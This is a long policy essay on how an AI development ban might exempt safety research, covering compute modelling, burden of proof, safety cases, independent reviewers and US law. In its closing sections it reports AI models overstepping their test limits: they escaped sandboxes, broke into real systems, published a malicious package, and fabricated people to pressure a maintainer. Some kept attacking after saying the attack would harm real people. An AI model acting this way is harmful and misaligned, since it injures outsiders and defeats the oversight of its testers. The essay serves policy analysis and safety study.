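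*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggests principles for legislation but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. It proposes a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company can use a much more capable new model to improve future models. Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment. Its commitment, quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), covers only research that aims to improve capabilities, so Anthropic's safety researchers can use a new model immediately. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company is also delaying that training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

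These measures would not buy much time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives rough estimates from his group's forecasting model:

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

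Both estimates assume that the waiting period applies throughout the acceleration. In the forecasting model, the six-week delay has an effect of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

Häggström considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate and wants companies to stop, not just slow down. Lifland calls Amodei's plan a step in the right direction but thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. He doesn't believe researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. Since he thinks the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international agreement.

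Amodei has an obvious financial interest in a policy that lets his company keep developing and selling models. He could still be right about the value of a year or two of research, but he has not estimated how much risk that research would remove.

### Four options from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, considers how one country could slow its own companies. Gan describes its four options, which treat safety research very differently:

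| Option | Example | Effect on safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Pause improvements in capability | All compute serves customers | Dedicated safety research stops too |
| Set minimum shares of compute | 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research | Has a guaranteed share, with at most 5 percent left for capability research |
| Make companies use older models for AI research | Models must be nine months old | Can continue, but may also have to use older models |
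| Limit each company's risk | 1 percent existential risk a month, as judged by outside assessors | Can continue, and companies need more of it to stay under the limit |

The first option is a temporary ban on improving capabilities, with no safety exemption. The second goes further than an exemption by requiring companies to do safety research. Requiring them to publish it would help outsiders check that the work is really about safety, but would also give any useful capability methods to everyone, including people breaking the rules.

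The fourth option lets companies decide how to meet the limit, but someone has to estimate the risk each month. Lifland accepts that governments should be able to block dangerous models, but he expects their judgments to be disputed because the science of risk assessment is so poor. He thinks limits on compute are a better way to slow AI down for now.

### How much safety research would be enough?

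Gan uses an economic model to test whether a government could keep promises to limit both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the delay to AI development. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control. The scenario runs from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it is better than the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, which takes 18 months at full speed. The government allows a delay of up to 12 months, because the AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The laboratory therefore has 30 months in total.

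Gan measures danger as a *hazard*, the rate at which the catastrophe would happen if it had not happened already. The limit is 0.0492 a month, which corresponds to a probability of 4.8 percent a month if the hazard stays at that level. Without any safety research, just having the final model in operation would create a hazard of 2.82 a month:

*2.82 / 0.0492 ≈ 57*

Safety research has to reduce the hazard by a factor of 57, which takes about 5.8 halvings. If the laboratory puts all its compute into safety research, each halving takes about 2.9 months in Gan's scenario. The whole reduction then takes about 17 months, well within the 30 available. The 3.5 to 5 months that Lifland expects from Amodei's longer waiting period would be enough for between one and two halvings.

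But a laboratory that uses all its compute for safety research can't develop the final model. Under Gan's solution, *learn-then-replay*, the laboratory does only safety research for the first 12 months, then develops AI at the usual pace, a year behind schedule. Because its compute doubles every six months, it now has four times as much as it would have had at the same stage without the delay. Capability research that originally needed half of the laboratory's compute now needs only an eighth, so the other seven-eighths can go to more safety research.

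This reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent at full speed to 8 percent, even if safety research is only 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. If it is as productive as Gan assumes, the probability falls to 2 percent.

This hurts customers, who receive no service for 30 months. Over five years, they lose 13 percent of the value they would have received at full speed. The loss is small only because most of the five-year value comes late, when the laboratory has far more compute and better models. A company might not survive 30 months without customers, and then it would never provide that later value.

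A version with smaller losses for customers is possible if the government can be sure that safety research is at least as productive as Gan assumes. The laboratory spends 7.5 months on safety alone and then gives 21 percent of its compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. At the assumed productivity, the risk is again 8 percent. Customers lose only 4.1 percent of the five-year value, though they still lose about half of the value in the first two years.

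Even 8 percent is eighty times the 0.1 percent limit suggested earlier for a single exempt project. Gan's monthly limit also permits much more danger than it appears to. If the hazard stayed at the limit for all 30 months, the total probability of catastrophe would be 77 percent. The total probability is much lower under learn-then-replay because the hazard is far below the limit for most of that time.

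### Nobody knows how productive safety research is

All of these results depend on how quickly safety research reduces the hazard. Without measurements of this rate, Gan inferred it from the AI Futures Project's judgment that strict outside review of safety would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treated this review as a 12-month pause with safety research at its usual level, 5 percent of compute. To produce that reduction, each month of research would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The model is therefore not evidence that safety research works, because it starts from the forecasters' belief that extra time for safety would help a great deal.

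The table shows how the answer changes with the lowest productivity the government can't rule out, expressed as a fraction of Gan's assumption. Each learning time is 17.2 months divided by that fraction.

| Lowest possible productivity | Minimum learning time | Can the government keep both promises? | Five-year value lost by customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 months | Yes | 4.1 percent |
| 0.69 | 25 months | Yes | 13 percent |
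| 0.6 | 29 months | Unknown | Unknown |
| 0.5 | 34 months | No | None of the policies works |
| 0.25 | 69 months | No | None of the policies works |

If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, no division of compute can meet both limits. The pessimists whom Carlsmith describes would put its productivity near zero. Amodei argues that today's models have made alignment research far more productive than it was a few years ago, but he doesn't give a number that could be used in Gan's model.

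The 75 percent figure is also a judgment, and a high one. Gan cites a forecasting group's estimate of a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. If the probability at full speed were 25 percent and the monthly limit stayed the same, the laboratory would need about 3.6 halvings, which would take between ten and eleven months. Safety research would be more likely to meet the limit, but there would also be less risk for it to remove.

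The 12-month delay is just as uncertain. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the main American advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, and that this matters more than a research lead of a few months. If the United States could therefore tolerate a 24-month delay, the laboratory would have 42 months, and safety research might be enough even if it were only 41 percent as productive as assumed. The 41 percent figure is a minimum because the laboratory also has to build the model.

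### What if safety research also advances capabilities?

In Gan's model, safety research has no effect on capabilities, so the laboratory's first year is a complete pause. The critics who say the two can't be separated would reject this assumption. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan finds that committing compute to safety before knowing how well the research works has little downside "unless safety work also advances capability".

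Even a small overlap between safety and capability research could matter. Suppose a laboratory usually uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, and ten chips doing safety research advance capabilities as much as one chip doing capability research. If the laboratory moves all its compute to safety, capabilities advance as much as if it used 10 percent for capability research, a fifth of the usual amount. Gan assumes that quadrupling the compute for capability research only doubles its speed, so cutting it to a fifth leaves the research going at about 45 percent of its usual speed. If it took a hundred safety chips to equal one capability chip, the speed would still be 14 percent.

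These ratios are illustrative. The real ones are unknown and probably differ a lot between projects. A tool for detecting deception may do little for capabilities, while a better way of training models to follow instructions may do a great deal. An exemption for all "safety research" would include both. A regulator could considerably reduce the exemption's overlap with capabilities research by excluding the second kind of project, even if it misclassified some cases.

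### Are stronger models worth waiting for?

Gan's model can also be used to test the claim that safety researchers need stronger AI models. Suppose the laboratory has to choose when to start a 12-month pause in capability research, during which it can use the freed compute for safety. If it starts immediately, its researchers study a model that can automate software engineering. If it waits, they can study a stronger model, but people have to live with more dangerous models before the research is done.

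| Productivity of safety research on the strongest model, compared with the first | Early knowledge that still helps at the end | Best time to start | Risk if the pause starts immediately | Risk if it starts at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | All | Immediately | 15 percent | 15 percent |
| Three times as high | All | Immediately | 15 percent | 15 percent |
| The same | Half | After 2.1 months | 31 percent | 31 percent |
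| Three times as high | Half | After 9.2 months | 30 percent | 27 percent |

Waiting helps noticeably only in the last case, by about three percentage points. It matters much more whether lessons from early models still apply to later ones. If half of that knowledge is lost, the remaining risk roughly doubles.

These results support research on the strongest existing models more than they support building stronger ones. They don't settle the matter, because Gan tests nothing beyond a threefold improvement. Someone who thinks researchers can learn almost nothing about superintelligence from weak models would expect a much larger difference. But that person should also doubt that researchers would learn enough from the deception study's new model to justify the danger, since it too would be far weaker than a superintelligence.

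### Which safety research should a ban allow?

A ban should at least let researchers keep and examine models that already exist. This adds little risk if the models are secure, and Amodei's account suggests researchers still have a lot to learn from them. A law that bans possession, as Sanders and Casar propose, would need an explicit exemption for this work.

Using those models as automated alignment researchers is harder to justify. They could do far more research than people can during a ban of only a few years, but they could also discover better ways of building AI. An exemption could specify the model, its compute and the questions it may work on, and require a check of the results before they leave the laboratory. The regulator could end the exemption if most of the results were as useful for building models as for controlling them. A government that expected its ban to last decades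 would have less reason to take the risk.

A project that has to build a more capable model, like the deception study, has the weakest case for an exemption. Its researchers should have to try the experiment on existing models first, and explain what they expect to learn that they couldn't learn from those models. If they find that deception becomes much harder to detect as models improve, they will have some evidence that they need a more capable model.

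## Who should decide, and what must an applicant show?

Suppose the deception researchers have some evidence from experiments on existing models that they need a more capable one, and they apply for an exemption to train it. The decision depends on the quality of their evidence, who has to prove what, who reads the application and who can overturn the result.

### The burden of proof

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. The regulator refuses the project if the applicant has to show that it is safe, and allows it if the regulator has to show that it is dangerous. This matters a great deal for powerful models, because tests can't yet show whether the chance of a catastrophe is above or below 0.1 percent.

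METR (2026) faced such a case when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey, counted a missing answer as a negative one, and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report, but later evidence, including METR's own tests, suggested that the model was not capable enough to create that risk. If this had been an application for an exemption, a regulator would have had to send it back under the first rule and approve it under the second.

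A ban should normally put the burden of proof on the applicant. The legislature has already decided that this kind of work is dangerous, and the applicant runs the tests, holds the data and gains from approval. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes similar arrangements in American licensing of aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors, where companies must demonstrate safety before approval.

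Evidence costs money, so a university group may have a safer project than a large company and still be unable to prove it. The regulator can reduce this problem by asking for less evidence when the possible harm is smaller. The drug company, for example, might only have to show what data it trained its model on and that the model can do little outside chemistry.

### Classes of work or single projects?

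Reviewing every project separately takes a lot of people. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff members almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, according to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). If each application took six reviewers three months, 200 applications would take 300 person-years.

A legislature can avoid much of this work by exempting whole classes of research, so that anyone whose project fits the description can register it and start. Class exemptions suit research in which all projects are about equally dangerous, such as examining an existing model inside a secure facility. They don't suit the deception study, because two laboratories could describe it in the same words and differ greatly in how well they would contain the model.

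Class exemptions also tend to cover things nobody meant to exempt. California's SB 1047, the vetoed 2024 bill on the largest AI models, at first exempted "derivative" models from most of its requirements, and copies of existing models counted as derivatives. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out in its analysis for a hearing that June, *SB 1047* (2024), that a developer could train a model, copy it unaltered to different hardware and treat the copy as exempt. The committee closed this loophole. A class exemption is safer if it rests on things an inspector can check, such as which model the researchers are using, where it is and how much compute they have.

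### What goes into a safety case?

For a single project, the applicant would submit a safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a voluntary document about the company's own models, but its section on misalignment has the structure a regulator might ask for. The section makes eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports the claim about misalignment with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, an examination of how it trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests. It also lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

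Numbering the claims helps a reviewer see which ones the conclusion depends on. If a case needs four independent claims to be true, and the reviewer is 95 percent confident in each, the chance that all four are true is only about 81 percent. If harm occurs only when two independent safeguards both fail, and each has a 5 percent chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 0.25 percent. The two cases could look equally careful on paper. An applicant will prefer to describe its safeguards as independent, so the reviewer should look for a single fault that would defeat several of them at once, such as a model that can tell when it is being tested.

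SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), also required developers to write a safety protocol. In the version of 5 June 2024, the protocol had to name specific tests and the results that would be good enough, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. The tests had to allow for the chance that experts would train the model further to bring out dangerous abilities, and that someone would use it to create another dangerous model. The developer also had to state when it would shut the model down completely.

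These requirements were for companies that wanted to show that a model was safe to use or release. A safety case for the deception study can't depend on the model being honest, because the researchers want a model that deceives its testers. They would have to show instead that:

- the model can't get out of the laboratory, and nobody can steal it;
- the experiment would not work on an existing model;
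- the results would help careful developers more than people who are breaking the ban;
- they will destroy the model or lock it away when the study ends.

The researchers should also have to show that their safeguards keep working. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report for security specialists, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers (automated filters for dangerous uses). The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and it raised its assessment of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon. A safety case that described the filter as designed would have been wrong during those eleven months.

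### When developers exempt themselves

The least burdensome procedure is to let applicants judge their own projects. SB 1047 originally did this. The bill placed duties on developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million of compute to train, but did not ban the models. A developer could avoid most of these duties by declaring a *limited duty exemption* before training began.

To qualify for an exemption, the developer had to determine that the planned model would be no more capable in general than another model that either already had an exemption or was outside the bill's scope and clearly lacked hazardous capabilities. The developer then sent the state a certificate, under penalty of perjury, explaining its reasons. A developer that made an honest mistake could stay within the law by reporting the error within 30 days of finishing training and not operating the model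 until it had met the ordinary requirements.

Developers could exempt a model by comparing it with one that was already exempt. This saved them work, but it also let mistakes spread. If one company wrongly exempted a dangerous model, a second company could cite that model to exempt an equally capable one.

The Assembly committee removed the exemption in June 2024. It found the requirement to assess a model that did not exist yet confusing, and quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which called this a "perpetual catch-22". The Chamber said a developer couldn't know whether its model qualified without training it, and couldn't train it without knowing. This was an exaggeration, because the bill's text let a developer that couldn't claim the exemption in advance train the model with the required precautions and claim the exemption later.

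The committee's other, better reason was that the bill treated models above the threshold as inherently risky, so completely exempting some of them made little sense. After the change, every developer of a covered model had to assess the model's risks. From 2028, developers would also need a certificate from an accredited outside auditor.

Some of the bill's supporters regretted the removal because they thought it would make compliance more expensive without improving safety, especially for companies behind the leaders, which could easily have claimed the exemption. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, complained that people had repeatedly and willfully misrepresented the clause. He expected that a company training a $100 million model in 2026 could have claimed the exemption because somebody else would already have trained a bigger one. The governor vetoed the final bill on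 29 September 2024. The law firm Foley (2024) reports that his concerns included which models it covered, so removing the exemption had not settled that question.

The supporters had a point about weaker models, but self-certification is riskier under a ban. A company that wrongly exempted itself from SB 1047 would have skipped some precautions on a model it was allowed to build anyway, whereas under a ban it would be building something illegal for everyone else. The threat of a perjury charge may deter lying, but it does little to prevent honest overconfidence, which is probably more common. Self-certification therefore suits only classes of work with very little hazard.

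### What can outside reviewers establish?

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best available evidence of what independent experts can do. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the company's internal version of the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review "relatively lightweight", and they did not yet have the access that METR's six embedded staff received that month.

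Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

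This would be a problem for an applicant who wanted to build a stronger model. The main reason to believe current models are safe is that they can't do enough damage, and that reason gets weaker as capabilities grow. The deception researchers couldn't rely on Anthropic's conclusion and would need better evidence about safeguards than Anthropic had.

The reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report. These led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

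METR had better terms for its November assessment of research acceleration. Anthropic no longer had a veto, although it still removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and explain whether its findings depended on them. It also published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still can't check the conclusions themselves, but they know how much they are relying on METR's word.

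Access allowed METR to disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Several proposed bans have a similar threshold, so the same disagreement could determine whether a model is legal.

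Heavy redaction can be avoided. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

Even with more access, an honest, expert reviewer may only be able to make a well-informed guess about what a model can do. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged that the model probably couldn't automate long research projects fully and reliably, but it based that judgment partly on trends and a little information from Anthropic.

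METR had no power to refuse Anthropic permission, whatever it found. A reviewer of exemptions needs that power, and the table compares four possible holders.

| Who decides | Advantage | Weakness | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant, by self-certification | Fast, and knows the project best | Gains from saying yes | Registered classes of low-hazard work |
| A government agency | Can demand evidence and punish violations | Often short of experts; open to political pressure | Final decisions on single projects |
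| Independent assessors | Expert, and can publish criticism | Depend on access, and often on the industry for staff and information | Examining safety cases for the agency |
| An international body | Other countries are more likely to trust it | Members may delay rivals or collect their secrets | The few projects that could alarm another country |

These options work better together. An agency could decide after independent assessors report on the safety case, and an international body could take part when a project is large enough to look like a national effort to build superintelligence. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would involve inspectors from rival states in much smaller projects, because any medium-sized training run would need approval. That would reassure other governments, but the drug company would also have to wait for the inspectors.

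### Two hundred applications

Every reviewer makes mistakes, and even a small error rate can do a lot of harm when there are many applications. Suppose reviewers receive applications for 200 projects, of which 20 are dangerous and 180 are safe. If they reject 90 percent of the dangerous projects and 20 percent of the safe ones, they will approve 2 dangerous projects and refuse 36 safe ones.

The regulator might be pleased with this, because 144 of the 146 approved projects are safe. But if each dangerous project has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of the two does so is

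*1 − 0.95² = 9.75 percent*

A 99 percent catch rate would let through an average of only 0.2 dangerous projects and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 1 percent. Requiring approval from two independent reviews, each with the original error rates, would achieve this catch rate, but it would also reject more of the safe projects.

| Procedure | Dangerous projects approved, on average | Safe projects approved | Safe projects refused | Chance of catastrophe |
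|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 20 | 180 | 0 | 64 percent |
| One review that catches 90 percent | 2 | 144 | 36 | Nearly 10 percent |
| Two independent reviews, and both must approve | 0.2 | 115 | 65 | 1 percent |
| One better review that catches 99 percent | 0.2 | 144 | 36 | 1 percent |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | 180 | None from exempt projects |

Refusing everyone is better when the safe projects can't remove as much risk as the dangerous ones add. In the earlier example of a leaky ban, a rival had a 6 percent chance of breaking the ban and causing a catastrophe. If that is the whole risk, even perfect safety research can remove only 6 percentage points. Exemptions reviewed with a 90 percent catch rate add nearly 10 points, so the regulator should refuse every application, even if most are good. With a 99 percent catch rate, exemptions are worthwhile if the approved research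 removes more than about 1 of those 6 points.

For someone who expects a 40 percent chance of catastrophe after the ban ends, even the 90 percent review is worthwhile if the approved research removes more than a quarter of that risk. Pessimists about AI therefore have a reason to accept a less accurate review if they think safety research works, though many of them don't think it does.

The regulator can also reduce the danger before the review starts by influencing who applies. If only 1 percent of applicants were dangerous, the 90 percent review would leave a risk of about 1 percent, the same as the better review leaves with the original applicants. High security requirements might discourage careless laboratories from applying, while a reputation for easy approval would attract them.

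A regulator wouldn't know what share of dangerous projects it catches, because a dangerous project that causes no accident looks just like a safe one. It could estimate that share by secretly adding fictional applications with serious flaws to the real ones. A team that catches 90 percent of flawed applications would catch 99 or more out of 100 only about once in 3,000 tests, so a test with 100 fictional applications could distinguish a good review from an excellent one. But it would measure only the kinds of flaw that the testers had thought of.

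A second review also helps less when reviewers share the same blind spots. If one of the 20 dangerous projects involves a model that behaves perfectly in every known test, all the reviewers may approve it, however many there are. The chance of catastrophe then stays at about 5 percent.

### Appeals and vetoes

Appeals can allow more safe projects to go ahead, but they can also raise the chance of catastrophe. Suppose all 54 refused applicants appeal, 36 safe and 18 dangerous, and a new panel with the same error rates decides each case afresh. On average, it approves about 29 of the safe projects and 1.8 of the dangerous ones. The chance of catastrophe rises from nearly 10 percent to nearly 18 percent.

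Letting people appeal against approvals has the opposite effect. A panel that re-examines the 146 approved projects acts as the second independent review in the table and lowers the risk to 1 percent. A system that lets only applicants appeal is therefore biased towards approval, even if every panel is fair.

Applicants still need some protection from careless or hostile decisions. They could have the right to appeal if the regulator ignored evidence or broke its own rules, and to reapply when they have something new to show. But an appeal in which different people just review the same safety case gives a dangerous project another chance to be approved by mistake.

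The same arithmetic applies to vetoes as to extra reviews, provided that veto holders judge only safety. A rival government might block a good project to stop the host country from getting ahead, and a competing company would. It would help to require written reasons for each veto and have independent assessors check whether they concern safety. Each extra veto also adds delay.

### What would American courts allow?

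US law limits how a government could run such a system. Mark and Scher conclude that a licensing scheme for AI models would survive in court if Congress drafted the law carefully. Scher, who also worked on the draft treaty, wants restrictions to succeed, but the analysis mostly covers ways they could fail.

Mark and Scher expect courts to extend the First Amendment's protection of speech to the algorithms behind AI models, but not to a model's weights, the numbers set during training. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. If courts do treat AI development as speech, a licensing scheme may need clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a rule that the government must justify a refusal. A scheme that regulates only the time, place and manner of speech, whatever its content, would not need these safeguards.

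The last safeguard conflicts with putting the burden of proof on the applicant. As a compromise, the statute could list the evidence a safety case must contain. The applicant would have to supply that evidence, and a regulator that refused an application would have to show which part was missing or inadequate. No court has ruled on such an arrangement for AI.

Outright bans carry more legal risk than licences. Courts presume that a *prior restraint*, an order that forbids publication in advance, is unconstitutional. The government must prove that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Mark and Scher warn that a moratorium on AI development could come close to being a prior restraint. A working exemption process might help a ban in court, because it gives researchers a regular way to get permission.

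The same rule makes it hard to keep exempt research secret. In 1979, a federal court stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information, so higher courts never decided the question. The government had plenty of evidence of what a hydrogen bomb can do, but it would have much more trouble proving that a paper on training methods would cause immediate and irreparable damage, even if the paper halved the cost of building a banned model.

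Administrative law is a problem mainly because it is slow. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, the Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides questions of major economic or political importance. Since 2024, judges have also stopped deferring to an agency's reading of the statute it administers. If an agency decided that "medical technology" included a general language model that chemists use, a court could overrule it. Congress would therefore have to write at least the outline of the exemption itself.

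The agency would also have to give reasons and evidence for its rules, because courts can strike down *arbitrary and capricious* ones. A major rule can take about eight months, with 90 days of White House review, 60 days of public comment and another 90 days of review. Ho and colleagues estimated from benchmark scores that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of six each year, or about 3.3 in eight months. A separate approval for collecting information from companies can take more than six months. Congress can waive many of these steps, and Mark and Scher think it must.

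An exemption would also give a laboratory legal rights. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether he might be at fault. A laboratory with millions of dollars invested in an exempt project could similarly demand a hearing before losing its exemption, although the government can act first if danger is imminent. Mark and Scher recommend licences that lapse unless the regulator renews them. A project whose licence must be renewed every two years has a weaker claim to continue than one with a permanent licence.

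Vague definitions are especially risky in criminal law because courts can refuse to enforce a criminal statute if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which allows up to 20 years in prison for some violations, seems vulnerable to this objection because it uses the phrase "could lead to" superintelligence. A numerical limit on compute is much clearer, though it measures danger less well. A legislature could use a clear limit to define the crime and leave harder judgments about danger to the exemption process, where the worst outcome for an honest applicant is a refusal.

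### Keeping the reviewer independent

A regulator is *captured* when it serves the people it is supposed to control. Capture is likely in AI because few people understand the most advanced models, and most of those people either work for the companies that build the models or have friends who do.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to be a real check on it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. He also thinks METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work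 inside banks, but banks don't have the power to remove those supervisors.

METR's published reviews are fairly strong evidence that its industry ties do not keep it quiet. It exposed a counting error, called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and disagreed about the warning threshold. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because it would apply even if no METR employee had ties to the industry.

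Companies can also gain influence before any review begins by helping to write the law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress and that later leaked. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that it would override important state laws and set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block an AI system. Amodei replied that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, but he defended its record and listed safety measures that had cost it money. A high bar for blocking a system effectively puts the burden of proof on the regulator. If a similar rule applied to exemptions, even an independent reviewer would have to approve most applications.

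Incumbents may also want strict rules, because a company that can afford a thousand-page safety case benefits if its smaller competitors can't. If the regulator publishes successful safety cases, with dangerous details removed, later applicants can reuse the arguments.

Politicians are also a threat, because a government may want an exemption granted to its favorite company or refused to a critic's. SB 1047 would have put its regulator under a board of five, including one member each from industry, academia and the open-source community, and the Assembly committee hoped this mix would keep the work "fair and free of bias". But the governor would have appointed three of the five, subject to approval by the state senate, so a governor with a friendly senate could have controlled the majority.

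A better design would divide the appointments more evenly and give members long, fixed terms. Reviewers should not hold shares in AI companies or review their former employers, and they should wait some years before taking jobs with applicants. The agency, not the applicant, should choose the outside assessors and pay them, from a fee that is the same whether the project passes or fails. Assessors also need METR's right to disclose that a company has removed evidence, and a secure way to show that evidence to a court or a legislative committee. Otherwise, a company could hide the worst facts about its project by calling them trade secrets.

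## What can go wrong after a project is exempted?

Even an independent and expert regulator can only judge a plan. Once the work starts, the researchers may have an accident or gradually depart from the plan, and other people may obtain what they made. No project has yet run under an exemption from an AI ban. But safety testing is one of the activities people most often want to exempt, and in 2026 it went wrong at several organisations.

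### Safety tests that attacked real people

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then broken into Hugging Face's systems. This incident helped persuade Amodei to support pacing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company responded by searching 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations in total.

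The models were supposed to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional network. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but they had it because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

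The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given the models it was testing the internet access a human attacker would have. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to Mythos 5, which AISI had run 43 times. In the most serious case, the model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer who approves its changes. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

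Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which would give a laboratory that ran 1,000 tests about a 4 percent chance of at least one incident. AISI's rate with Mythos 5 was more than one in five, though on a single difficult challenge with the internet deliberately left open. A safety case therefore has to state how many times the researchers will run an experiment and under what conditions, because an incident that is very unlikely in one run may be likely in a hundred thousand.

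### Bad set-up or bad behaviour?

The organisations made different mistakes. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic and Meta connected theirs to the internet by accident, and AISI did so deliberately. He thinks they all failed to monitor their tests: "You just don't test without monitoring." In the same article, the safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn calls AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice", but agrees that it should have had monitoring designed for it from the start.

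AISI found other faults in its own set-up. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the model to treat the task as unsolvable within its limits. AISI had also not told the models to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. But these faults don't fully explain the misbehaviour, since it sometimes occurred even when the model had what it needed to solve the task properly.

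Anthropic at first considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. In September, after a longer investigation that also found a fourth incident, it concluded instead that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and had been reckless in pursuing the task. It also regretted making strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said. A regulator should likewise be careful about accepting a laboratory's first explanation of an accident.

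Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested how much evidence would stop the attack on the maintainer. They took the model's summary of its work, added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. With about four added facts, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But even with 16, it kept attacking in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

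Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. This matters because an applicant's safety case might cite a model's sensible answers as evidence that it will behave sensibly. AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

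### The cost of keeping a model isolated

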